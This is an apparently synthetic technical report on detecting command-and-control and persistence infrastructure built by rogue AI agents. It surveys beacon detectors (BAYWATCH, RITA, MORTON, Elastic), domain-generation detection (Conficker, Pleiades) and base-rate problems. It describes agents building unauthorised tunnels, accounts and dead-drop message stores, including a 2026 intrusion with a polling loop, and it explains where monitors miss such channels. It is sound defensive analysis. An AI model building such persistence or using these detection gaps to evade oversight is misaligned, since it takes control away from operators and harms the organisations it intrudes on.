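# Detecting command-and-control and persistence infrastructure built by rogue AI agents

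## Command and control, persistence and what a network monitor can see

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which compromised machines receive instructions and return results. Network defenders have spent about two decades learning to find such channels, first those of botnets (large groups of hijacked computers under one operator) and later those of espionage groups that stay inside a single organisation for months. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that acts over many steps. In 2025 and 2026, some agents began setting up accounts, tunnels, relays and message stores that nobody had asked for. These are self-built persistence infrastructure when they let the agent, or a later one, keep access or pass on what it has learned.

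It is an open question whether methods developed against botnets would detect command-and-control infrastructure built by rogue AI agents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. A more specific answer depends on what traffic an agent has to produce, which logs a defender keeps, and how many false alarms the defender's staff can investigate in a day.

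### Why malware needs a control channel

Most malware is simple by design. The implant, the software left on a compromised machine to carry out instructions, can typically list files, run a command, copy data out and fetch another program. A remote human operator, not the implant, looks at what has been sent back and decides which files are worth stealing and which neighbouring machine to try next. The implant therefore has to contact its control point, often through a short, repeated contact called a beacon.

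The arrangement lets an attacker change plans without replacing the code, and an analyst who captures a small implant learns little from it. Some malware does nothing until a particular command arrives. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014) point out in *Command & Control* that this delay also defeats automated systems that run a suspect program for a few minutes and record what it does.

But this dependence on C2 is also a weakness, and Gardiner and colleagues identify C2 as a good place to interrupt an attack. By 2014 keeping intruders out had become very hard, because attackers were rewriting malicious files too fast for signatures of known files to keep up. The antivirus company Kaspersky reported more than two unique samples per second. If an implant cannot reach its operator, the machine is still compromised, but the documents stay on it. Even if defenders find the channel late, they can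 get some idea of what left the network and where it went.

Some malware, however, depends much less on outside instructions. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, carried most of its instructions with it because its developers could not count on reaching the plant's control systems over the internet. This design leaves much less traffic for a network monitor to detect. It was rare and expensive for human developers to build, but it becomes relevant again with AI agents.

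In the simplest C2 channel, every implant contacts one central server, originally over the chat protocol IRC and later over ordinary web requests. This is easy to run, but blocking or seizing the server cuts off all the implants at once. Attackers therefore abandon an address as soon as it appears on blocklists, or they use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), code that computes many domain names, a few of which the operator registers as meeting points. In peer-to-peer designs, infected machines pass commands to one another without a central server. These networks are harder to take down, but a company that has no business use for peer-to-peer traffic can block it.

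The technique that matters most for what follows is the dead drop, a public or shared location where one party leaves data for another so that the two never connect directly. MITRE's *Command and Control*, part of a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes several variants that run over legitimate web services. In the narrowest variant, which MITRE calls a dead drop resolver, a post on a public site holds only the address of the real control server. In others, all communication goes through the service: the attacker posts commands, and the compromised machine returns its output as a forum comment, a proposed change to a software project or an edit to a shared document. These services help attackers hide because machines on the victim's network were probably using the same service before the attack began, and the service already encrypts its traffic.

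### Persistence on a machine and persistence outside it

Persistence is continued access to a system after a session ends, a machine restarts or a defender intervenes. Attackers traditionally achieve it by adding something to the machine itself, such as a scheduled job that restarts the implant every hour, a program that loads at start-up or an extra login key. A defender who finds the machine can remove the attacker's access by wiping it.

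Wiping and rebuilding a compromised machine does not remove persistence that relies on outside accounts and storage. Suppose an intruder has opened an account with a file-sharing service and saved working credentials and notes on the layout of the victim's network there. The defender has to revoke every saved credential, without necessarily knowing which ones were saved, and persuade the company that runs the service to close the account.

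Some techniques combine command and control with persistence. MITRE describes attackers who misuse the remote-working features of programming software to open a tunnel, an encrypted connection that carries other traffic inside it. The tunnel program runs on the victim's machine, but the attacker controls it through an account on a site such as GitHub, logging in through the same portal as any developer.

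An outside store of notes and passwords is weaker than an implant in that it does nothing until an intruder reads it, and its passwords stop working once the defender changes them. It is a convenience for a human intruder, who can remember the victim's network from one day to the next, but it may be an agent's only memory.

### What counts as a rogue agent

A rogue agent is an agent taking actions that neither its operator nor its user authorised, whatever its reason. Motive is left out of the definition because it changes very little for somebody defending a network. An unauthorised tunnel is the same whether the agent built it to escape its developers or to score well on a test. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,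 had not gone rogue but had done what its testers asked and cheated along the way. That is a reasonable description of the agent's aims, but this report defines "rogue" by whether the actions were authorised.

"Rogue" also covers several different kinds of event. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An agent breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. It breaks out when it leaves the environment built to contain it. In a full escape, it would go on running where its developer could no longer stop it. In insider infiltration, it would work against an organisation from a trusted position within. According to Sourbut, breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical,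 though perhaps not for long.

The distinction is useful for detection because each type leaves traces with a different party. The victim of a break-in can look for unusual connections at the edge of its own network. A breakout shows up first, if at all, on the network of whoever was running the agent. After a full escape, the relevant traffic might cross only rented servers, whose owner sees a paying customer. An infiltrating agent would have legitimate credentials and a legitimate reason to be connected, so network monitoring would reveal almost nothing suspicious.

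### Where the decisions are computed

With ordinary malware the operator's decisions have to cross the victim's border. With an agent this depends on where the language model is running.

An agent consists of a model and a fairly small program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model the history of the task so far, receives a command, executes it, adds the output to the history and repeats. The strongest models need data-centre hardware, so the model normally runs on its provider's servers, while the loop program runs on a user's computer or in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code). The resulting network traffic looks like C2, because a machine repeatedly sends out results and receives commands through an encrypted connection. But this traffic is authorised, and an alarm set to catch it would go off for every legitimate agent on the network.

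If such an agent breaks into another organisation, the attack looks much like a traditional one from the victim's side. Commands still cross the network border, but an agent sends them instead of a human operator. Older detection methods have their best chance of working here, although defenders can no longer rely on habits they associate with human operators, such as working hours.

If the agent copies the loop program onto a compromised machine and gives it a key to a commercial model service, the victim's network carries requests to a well-known AI company. Many organisations allow this traffic, and no attacker-owned server appears in the logs.

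The remaining possibility is that the model itself has moved. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts AI disasters by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", roughly a model running beyond the reach of its developer's safety measures. If the model ran on hardware inside the victim's network, its decisions would not need to cross the network's border, much as with Stuxnet. Copying a large model there would be conspicuous. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but a small model of a few gigabytes would pass for a software download.

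In all of these arrangements, the agent may still need external memory. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless a program feeds it back in, and operators often delete a sandbox when the task ends. To carry on, an agent has to write its notes somewhere that outlives the session. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives this as the purpose of the channel that the agent improvised from public text-sharing and file-drop sites in the July 2026 intrusion. A defender who looks only for an implant that requests orders at regular intervals may therefore miss an agent that makes its own decisions, which could get by with a few small, irregular reads and writes on a service that many employees already use.

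### Points of observation

Nearly all web traffic now runs inside TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. TLS hides the content of a connection, including the exact page and any password, but leaves the network addresses at both ends and the timing and size of the packets visible. Most connections also expose the server's name, because the client sends it unencrypted at the start so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right one. What a defender can still learn depends on where the log comes from.

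| Point of observation | What it records | What encryption leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses and ports of each attempted connection, including refused ones | All of this, but no content |
| Web proxy (a relay for the organisation's web traffic) | Sites requested and amounts sent; pages and content if the proxy decrypts | Site name and amounts, unless the proxy decrypts |
| Name server | Domain names that each machine looks up, including names that do not exist | All of this if machines use the organisation's own server; almost nothing if they send encrypted lookups elsewhere |
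| Flow records | Endpoints, times and byte counts of each connection, without content | All of this |
| Cloud identity logs | Which account or key signed in, from where, and in many services what it then did | All of this, since the service is itself one end of the encrypted connection |

The exposed server name can be misleading. In domain fronting, which MITRE also lists, the client puts one name in the readable opening of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same delivery network hosts both sites, it may forward the request to the hidden one, and the defender's log contains only the harmless name. A newer extension to TLS encrypts the server name itself. An organisation can get round both by decrypting traffic at its proxy, but this reduces privacy and breaks some applications, including any that refuse the proxy's certificate.

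Dead drops on popular services are hard to distinguish from normal traffic. A proxy log may show that a machine sent four kilobytes to a code-hosting site, but every developer's machine does this every day. A defender needs to know which account received the data, and encryption hides that. Gardiner and colleagues recommend watching flow records for unusually large transfers as a sign of theft. This is sensible advice for catching someone copying out a database, but a page of an agent's notes is too small to stand out.

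Cloud identity logs fill part of this gap. If an agent creates a new access key in the cloud account of the company using it, the request may never touch the office network, but the cloud provider's log will record which account made it. However, a company can read only the logs of its own accounts. If the agent signs up for a free account with another service, that service holds the sign-in records and has no particular reason to look at them. The company providing the model may hold the best evidence, the text of the agent's commands, but the victim of a break-in has no access to that either.

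### How to judge a detector

The two usual measures of a detector are its detection rate, the share of malicious events it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags. An analyst looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real, which neither rate measures.

Suppose a company's logs yield 1,000,000 machine-destination pairs a day, each consisting of one internal machine and one outside destination it contacted, and ten of the pairs are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 9.9 of the 10 malicious pairs on average. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Analysts would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 10, or 1%, would be real. At ten minutes an alert, reading them all would take about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days.

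Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for intrusion detection in general. It is an application of Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm,

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)].

When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is nearly 1, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate P(A | not I) is also tiny. Axelsson's example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

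Improving the detection rate barely helps. With the false-positive rate held at 1 in 100,000, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alerts only from about 58% to 66%. In the company with a million pairs, perfect detection would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting false positives a hundredfold would make about half of the alerts real.

Axelsson found no experiments on the people who respond to intrusion alarms and turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The absence of an alarm is not very informative either, because intrusions are so rare that "no alarm, no intrusion" would be right nearly all the time even if the detector were switched off.

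A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it is independent of the first and equally good, running it on the 1,010 flagged pairs keeps 9.8 of the malicious ones and about one harmless one. Real tests are seldom so independent. For example, a program checking for updates contacts its server at regular intervals and may also be the only program in the company using that server, so tests for regularity and rarity can both flag it. Combining tests still helps, which is why beacon detectors such as BAYWATCH pass their candidates through a series of filters.

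The base rate for rogue agents is unknown, but on an ordinary company network it is presumably far below ten pairs in a million. If only one pair a day were malicious, the same detector would produce about a thousand false alerts for each true one.

### The case against naive anomaly detection

Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour rather than for attack patterns written down in advance, as signature detection does. This makes it appealing for finding agent-built infrastructure, for which very few signatures exist. Gardiner and colleagues recommend it for detecting C2 from unfamiliar malware. They suggest recording the usual communication patterns and data volumes for each machine and time of day, then investigating deviations.

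In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why hardly anyone was running machine-learning anomaly detection on real networks, although researchers had published a great deal about it. They explained that machine learning is good at sorting things into groups it has seen examples of. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which a new message resembles. An anomaly detector has examples only of harmless traffic and must recognise malicious traffic by its failure to fit. For that to work, the training data would have to cover nearly everything harmless that will ever happen on the network, which is the closed world of the title.

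Network traffic is a bad candidate for such a world. Sommer and Paxson stress how much volumes, durations and the mix of applications vary even within one network over short periods, with no attack in progress. Mistakes also do more harm here than in book recommendation, since a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. They also describe a "semantic gap": the detector reports unusual activity, which could be new software or an employee working late, but the analyst needs to know whether it was an attack.

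Their last complaint is that public data for testing detectors was scarce, and that researchers kept returning to synthetic attack traffic made for the US defence research agency DARPA in the late 1990s. Twelve years later, *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) still presented this problem as a set of research opportunities. The problem is worse for agents because the public record of real incidents is short and their behaviour changes with each generation of models.

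Agents also make normal behavior harder to define. A coding agent doing what its user wants may download forty packages, read documentation on sites nobody in the company has visited before and open connections at three in the morning. A baseline learned from human employees would flag most of that. A baseline that includes agents has to tolerate so much variety that a small message store could go unnoticed. Axelsson mentions a related flaw in early anomaly detectors, which an attacker could gradually train to accept the attack as normal.

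Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for this work to choose a narrow target, state which attacks they mean to catch, and find out why a detector flags what it flags. They did not conclude that the method was useless. Some agents run in conditions that suit this advice. A sandbox for testing a model may need to reach only twenty outside hosts, which its operator can list. Egress control, the rules that limit which outside destinations a machine may reach, can then refuse everything else and log each attempt. Harmless attempts should be few, so the base-rate problem largely goes away, and no one has to learn a baseline. However, if one of the twenty hosts accepts uploads, an agent can leave messages there without breaking the rules.

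## BAYWATCH and later detectors of regular beaconing

Malware usually checks its control point for orders on a timer, which leaves a regular pattern in connection logs even when the traffic is encrypted. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector for this pattern and tests it on the web-proxy logs of a company with more than 130,000 user devices. The logs held over 30 billion entries from five months, or roughly 1,500 web requests per device per day.

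BAYWATCH uses eight filtering steps to find regular contacts and discard those that look legitimate, such as update checks. Five of its seven authors also patented a method of this kind, and *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in detail.

### From log entries to a period

The software takes the source, destination and time from each log entry. It discards entries whose source or destination is on a list of known safe addresses. It then groups the remaining entries by source and destination and computes the intervals between successive contacts in each group.

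A day of data at one-second resolution is enough to find a program that calls every minute. Finding one that calls once a day takes weeks of data, and a month at one-second resolution contains about 2.6 million time slots per pair. The software therefore also produces coarser versions of the data, with slots of ten or sixty seconds, and joins days into weeks or months. A coarse slot records only whether at least one contact fell inside it, which saves computing time and also usefully hides small delays.

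The next step is spectral analysis, which looks for cycles in the data. Let x(n) be 1 if the machine contacted the destination in slot n and 0 otherwise, with N slots in total. The discrete Fourier transform gives the strength, or power, of a cycle that repeats k times over the whole window:

P(k) = | Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N) |², summed over all slots n.

One way to picture the sum is to wrap the day around a clock face k times and draw an arrow from the centre to each contact. The arrows point the same way and add up if the contacts always come at the same point in the cycle, but mostly cancel if they come at random points.

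Even random contacts produce some peaks, so the software needs a threshold. It repeatedly shuffles the slots, which keeps the number of contacts but destroys their order, and measures the highest peak after each shuffle. Only cycles that are stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data become candidates. A busy pair therefore automatically gets a higher threshold than a quiet one.

Some of the candidates are still wrong. A program that calls every 60 seconds also produces peaks at 30 and 20 seconds, because its contacts line up on those shorter cycles too. The software removes periods that the data rule out and checks the rest with autocorrelation, which compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by τ slots:

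A(τ) = (1/N) · Σ x(n) · x(n+τ).

With a shift of 60 seconds, nearly every contact in the copy lines up with a contact in the original. With a shift of 30 seconds, the contacts line up with empty slots and A is zero, so the 30-second candidate is rejected.

### A program that calls every 60 seconds

Suppose an implant calls its control point every 60 seconds. It makes 1,440 contacts a day, at intervals that differ only by small network delays. If the timing is perfect, all 1,440 arrows point the same way at k = 1,440, and the power is 1,440², or 2,073,600. If the contacts fell at random moments instead, the highest peak in the spectrum would typically be about 16,000. The implant's peak is about 130 times as high, so it would stand out even if the machine were switched off for part of the day.

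Somebody reading a news site produces a very different series. Opening a page sets off dozens of requests within a second or two, then the reader spends four minutes on an article or leaves for lunch. The intervals range from a fraction of a second to several hours, and none dominates. Active Countermeasures' *Are Beacons Evil* (2021) describes normal user behaviour as too sporadic to score high in beacon analysis.

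But suppose the company's chat program checks its server for a new version every 60 seconds. It also makes 1,440 contacts a day, with the same autocorrelation and the same power at the same frequency. The amounts of data may match too, since "no new version" and "no new orders" are both short replies. A more sensitive timing test would not help, because the timing is the same.

Real infections can be almost as regular as the invented one. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) examines captured traffic from a small office network where one of three Windows machines was infected with IcedID malware. The infected machine contacted its control server about every 302 seconds, varying by less than a second, over at least 69 sessions. Routine logins and directory lookups by the uninfected machines produced much larger bursts of traffic, so an analyst who started with the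 busiest machine would have examined an uninfected one first.

Five minutes is a common interval for harmless software too. In a draft master's thesis on BAYWATCH, Nikkhah Nasab plotted the gaps between web requests in ordinary company logs and found spikes at ten seconds and five minutes, probably from scheduled tasks and automatic updates. IcedID's 302-second beacon would have appeared next to the five-minute spike.

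### Sorting malware from update checkers

Timing cannot separate the two, so the patented method ranks regular pairs using other information. It starts with a periodicity score, which combines the autocorrelation with a dominance score, the share of intervals that match the detected period. If the intervals are 2, 5, 3, 5, 10, 5, 5 and 3 seconds and the detected period is 5 seconds, four of the eight match and the dominance score is 0.5. The 60-second implant would score close to 1.

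The software then raises the score if the domain name looks like a random string of letters or the intervals have a small standard deviation, and lowers it if the destination is popular. Hu and colleagues measure popularity by the number of different machines on the network that have contacted the destination. The update server for a common chat program might have thousands of visitors, while a malware control server might have one or two. An administrator gets a list with the most suspicious pairs at the top.

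Popularity is a sensible clue for ordinary malware, but it fails in two situations. The first is a harmless program with very few users. *MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) describes Gandalf, a legitimate tool for financial traders that looked up its server every two minutes. BAYWATCH's periodicity test flagged the tool, which presumably few other people in the company were using.

The other situation matters more for rogue agents. If an implant or an agent uses a dead drop on a large code-hosting or file-sharing site, a filter may discard the traffic before anyone tests its timing, because the site is among the most popular destinations on the network. In their experiment, Daihes and colleagues removed the 500,000 most popular host names on a public ranking and any host that at least 3% of the company's devices had contacted. They would otherwise have had too many pairs to process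 and too many software updates among the results. But such a filter would also hide a message store on a well-known website, however regularly an agent read from it.

### How precise is BAYWATCH?

Hu and colleagues report that BAYWATCH reliably exposes malicious beaconing that traditional security tools can miss. The results were less favorable when Daihes and colleagues compared it with their own competing detector, MORTON, on a week of name lookups from two global companies with 20,000 users. They could confirm as malicious 19% of the 365 machine-destination pairs that BAYWATCH flagged, or about 69, and 62% of the 77 devices that MORTON flagged.

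A precision of 19% is not bad for intrusion detection. Of about 52 alerts a day, ten are real, and one analyst spending ten minutes on each alert could almost keep up. Precision would be even lower if rogue agents were the only target, because their base rate is presumably lower.

There are several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. Daihes and colleagues tested BAYWATCH's periodicity step but left out most of the later ranking, which exists to remove false alarms. They also used name lookups, whereas Hu and colleagues used web-proxy logs. A machine stores the answer to a lookup for a while, so it may contact a server many times without looking it up again. Daihes and colleagues counted a detection as malicious only if the scanning service VirusTotal already associated the host with malware, so a server that an agent had just rented would have counted as unconfirmed.

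They also ran a laboratory test, in which they inserted simulated malware traffic into the real logs of 16,000 devices at eight companies. BAYWATCH's false-positive rate in this test never fell below 14.4%. MORTON detected 77% of the simulated beacons at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of simulated traffic. The 14.4% is hard to reconcile with the week at the two companies, where BAYWATCH flagged only 365 pairs among 20,000 users. Both figures probably depend as much on the test conditions as on the method.

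MORTON's clearest advantage over BAYWATCH is that it combines all of a device's lookups of unpopular hosts into hourly counts and looks for cycles in the total. BAYWATCH examines each pair of device and destination separately, so malware that spreads its contacts over several host names may leave too few in any one pair to form a pattern. MORTON did equally well whether the simulated malware used one host name or several, while BAYWATCH did markedly worse with several. MORTON was also much faster, processing 700,000 pairs in about 70 seconds, while BAYWATCH took almost three hours in its more accurate setting. But MORTON's alerts identify only the suspicious device, so an analyst still has to work out which destination caused the alert.

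### RITA and Elastic's beaconing rule

Defenders can now detect beacons without building their own detector by using RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics), an open-source program that reads flow records and gives each pair of addresses a beacon score from 0 to 1. Active Countermeasures, which maintains RITA, describes the underlying method in *Beacon Analysis*. Defenders record at least 12 hours of traffic at the network border, and preferably 24, remove destinations known to be safe, group the remaining traffic by address pair, and measure the time between the starts of consecutive sessions.

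RITA uses simpler statistics than BAYWATCH. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, explains that it calculates two for each pair. One is Bowley skewness, which measures how lopsided the intervals are. If a quarter of the intervals are shorter than Q1, half are shorter than Q2 and three quarters are shorter than Q3, then

skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).

For the 60-second implant, the three values might be 59.9, 60.0 and 60.1 seconds, which gives a skewness of 0. For the person reading the news, they might be 1, 5 and 90 seconds, which gives 0.91. The other statistic, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an interval from the median interval, and would be about a tenth of a second for the implant. Both statistics ignore extreme values, so one long gap while a laptop is asleep does not distort the score. Low values of both push the score towards 1, and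 the harmless chat program would get the same score as the implant.

The security company Elastic includes a different version in its monitoring software, described in *Network beaconing framework*. The software groups traffic by machine and program name rather than by machine and destination. Every hour it looks for signals that repeat at roughly regular intervals and for little variation in the number of bytes going each way. Unlike a network log, it shows an analyst that a regular contact came from the chat program, although someone could have hidden an implant inside that program.

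Elastic's alert for these results, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* (2023), has low severity and a risk score of 21 out of 100. It excludes 38 program names, including Outlook, Teams, PowerPoint, the writing assistant Grammarly, Microsoft's antivirus program and several of Elastic's own monitoring tools. A stricter rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*, fires only at a higher beaconing score but has the same severity and risk score. Elastic warns in the rule's notes that software updates, backups, health checks and any internal application that polls a server can also trigger it. The "high confidence" is that the traffic is regular, which is a much weaker claim than that it is malicious.

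The list of exclusions makes the rule usable but reduces its coverage. A few of the names belong to general-purpose programs that run whatever a user or a script gives them, and an agent with a command line uses such programs all the time. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), a system that writes detection rules from captured malware traffic, gives a rough idea of the trade-off. It reports running 981 harmless programs in a sandbox and recording the hosts, names and other features that appeared in their traffic. Removing anything that matched eliminated 88.8% of the background flows in malware recordings and 2.0% of the flows that mattered for security. The trade-off is worthwhile when malware has its own servers, but the loss could be much greater for a dead drop on a site that harmless programs also use.

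### Irregular intervals and AI agents

Attackers have long known that regular timing gives them away, and many tools can add random delays. Small delays have little effect on the detectors above, because they group traffic into coarse time slots. Larger delays weaken the pattern, but they also make the attacker wait longer for each reply. Varonis' *The Jitter-Trap* (2025) reports that the random delays attack tools generate have recognisable patterns too, which defenders can look for.

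Another response is to rely less on timing. In *Striking Back At Cobalt*, Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025) studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals and state-backed groups also use. Its implant checks in with a server at configurable intervals, and operators can make the exchange look like traffic to a well-known website such as Amazon. Parssegny and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each imitated website, using the sizes, directions and timing of packets. If a connection appeared to go to Amazon, they compared it with real Amazon traffic and with Cobalt Strike traffic imitating it.

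Their classifiers reached mean F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, and is 1 only if the classifier finds every malicious connection and raises no false alarms. Encrypted, disguised C2 can therefore be recognisable even without strict regularity, but the classifiers need examples of the tool to learn from. Cobalt Strike is a product that many attackers share, so a defender can buy a copy and record its traffic. An agent, however, can write a new script for each task, so a defender may have no other copy to train a classifier on.

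Only Sohail has tested beacon detection on something like agent traffic. He simulated agents using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to remote tools, alongside human browsing, routine automation and C2. RITA scored all eleven types of traffic 0.0. Sohail concludes that RITA does not detect ordinary agent traffic. An agent sends its next request only after the model has finished processing, so the gaps between requests vary with the difficulty of each step, and RITA is designed to detect gaps of nearly equal length.

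The experiment does not establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The simulated C2 also scored 0.0, even though it was almost perfectly regular. Sohail attributes this to the 60-second runs, which each produced fewer than twelve connection records, too few for RITA to calculate a score. The simulated agents' runs were equally short, and one agent scored zero despite sending requests at a steady pace, which uneven thinking time cannot explain. A fair test would need recordings of real agents that meet Active Countermeasures' 12-hour minimum.

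### What beacon detection takes for granted

All of these methods need repeated contact. Neither a Fourier transform nor a set of quartiles is meaningful for only three connections, and an agent that contacts outside systems only to save and reread its notes may not make many more than that.

These detectors also need a destination that stays the same, or at least a device whose separate contacts together form a pattern. An agent's message store could well stay in one place, since a later agent has to know where to look. But if the store is on a shared website, the agent's few visits are mixed with those of every other program on the machine that uses the site. Grouping traffic by program name, as Elastic does, would separate some of these visits.

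Finally, the contacts have to be somewhat regular. Agents that act one step at a time probably don't make regular contact, for the reason Sohail gives. But agents also write programs, which can make contact as regularly as any malware. Examples include a scheduled job that restarts a tunnel every hour and a script that waits for messages from another agent. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face involved a five-second polling loop, which would make 17,280 contacts in a full day. A periodicity test would easily detect a signal that strong, unless a popularity filter had already removed it.

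## Conficker, Pleiades and the detection of machine-generated domain names

Beacon detectors work best when an implant keeps contacting the same address. Botnet operators adopted domain generation algorithms (DGAs) to avoid fixed addresses, which Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) calls the weakest link of a botnet.

A DGA's list of names usually changes every day, so seizing today's address gains a defender very little by tomorrow. Blocklists cope badly with this. *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Woodbridge, Anderson et al., 2016) cites a review in which public blocklists covered less than 1.2% of the machine-generated names examined. Commercial lists covered from none to 99.5%, depending on the malware family. *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (Plohmann, Yakdan et al., 2016)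 reports that modern botnets had adopted DGAs extensively by then.

### Conficker and the race to register names

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, analyzed its first two versions. Each infected machine got the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Yahoo, and used it as the starting value of a random number generator, which then produced 250 domain names. Because every machine used the same date, they all produced the same names without being sent a list. The operator could run the same program in advance, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect.

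Once defenders had worked out the algorithm, they could run it too. By registering the names first, they could keep the author from using them, and they could count the infected machines by pointing the names at their own servers. They could not take over the botnet this way, because Conficker ran a downloaded file only if it carried the author's digital signature.

At first, one company did nearly all of this work. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, recounts that Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 it got help from Microsoft, the companies that run endings such as .com and .org, and ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN waived its fees, and the coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of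 Homeland Security, reports that the group had secured every name for the next ten days by the time it announced itself on 12 February.

Conficker's author responded with Conficker C, a version that computed 50,000 domain names a day. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, analyzed the code and found that it spread the names over 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each infected machine picked 500 names at random and tried them one by one, with 40 to 50 seconds between attempts. A full round took about six hours. If no attempt succeeded, the machine then slept for a day.

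If the operator registers one of the 50,000 names, a given machine has a 500 in 50,000, or 1%, chance of trying it that day. With m names registered, the chance that a machine reaches at least one of them is approximately

1 − 0.99^m.

An operator who registered 69 names on the same day could expect to reach half of the machines. Defenders had to block all 50,000 names to be sure of stopping this. Symantec estimated that an operator who registered just one new name a day would reach a third of the botnet within a month. That estimate is slightly high, since a 1% daily chance of reaching each machine compounds to about 26% over 30 days. Symantec also warned that the 1% was idealised, because some machines would be switched off or fail to connect.

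The working group had less than three weeks to organise this in more than a hundred countries, and some national registries would not block a name without a court order. Conficker C's domain names were also only four to nine letters long, so 150 to 200 a day already belonged to someone. An earlier version's list had included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines could have contacted the airline's website on 13 March.

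In March the group failed to block two names, and more machines upgraded to Conficker C as a result. On 1 April, when the new lists came into use, the group blocked every name on them. About a week later the author updated the botnet anyway, through a peer-to-peer channel in Conficker C that needed no domain names, and installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some members of the group had suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, since the attacker can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can block the names on it.

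The long list also made infected machines easier to detect. Unless defenders had registered the names, at most 200 of the 50,000 existed, so all but one or two of a machine's 500 lookups would fail. A name server answers such a lookup with an NXDOMAIN response, which means the requested domain does not exist. Ordinary computers produce few of these, mostly through typing errors and badly configured software.

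### How Pleiades finds an unknown algorithm

The Honeynet Project released a program that computed Conficker's names, so that network administrators could search their logs for them. But somebody had to capture and analyse the worm first. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, a 2012 paper by Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, describes Pleiades, a system that finds machine-generated names without a copy of the malware. It relies on the expectation that names from one algorithm will resemble each other and that machines with the same malware will look up some of the same names.

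Pleiades collects a day's NXDOMAIN responses at a point between the users and their name server, where the traffic shows which machine queried which name. It then groups the failed names in two separate ways.

The first grouping uses only the text of the names. Pleiades takes the names ten at a time and computes 33 statistics for each batch, including the lengths, the variety of endings, the frequency of short letter sequences and the entropy of the characters. Entropy measures how evenly a name spreads its characters:

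H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the name taken up by character c. It is a weak clue by itself. One of the machine-generated names that Antonakakis and colleagues list, "slsleujrrzwx", has an entropy of 3.08 bits, while "stackoverflow", the name of a popular programming site, has 3.55. The formula ignores the order of the letters, which is what makes the first name look odd to a person. Taking several statistics over ten names gives a much steadier picture, and a clustering algorithm then puts similar batches together.

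The second grouping ignores the text and looks at who asked. Pleiades builds a table M with a row for each machine and a column for each failed name. If a machine looked up k failed names, each of them gets a weight proportional to 1/k in its row, so that a broken server with thousands of failures does not dominate. After rescaling each column to add up to 1, the similarity of names a and b is

S(a, b) = Σ M(h, a) · M(h, b), summed over all machines h.

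The result is large if the same machines queried both names. Two people rarely make the same set of typing errors on the same day, whereas two machines infected with the first version of Conficker would share all 250 names. Conficker C is harder to detect this way because each machine chooses 500 names from 50,000. Two machines have only about five names in common on average, so the second grouping has little evidence to work with until a network has more than a few infections.

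Pleiades keeps only sets of at least 40 names that both groupings put together. A classifier trained on known DGAs and popular legitimate names then examines each set in batches of ten. If fewer than 75% of the batches get the same label, Pleiades discards the set as a mixture. It also discards sets that look legitimate or closely match a known DGA. It treats each remaining set as the output of a new DGA and trains a model of that DGA to recognise other infected machines.

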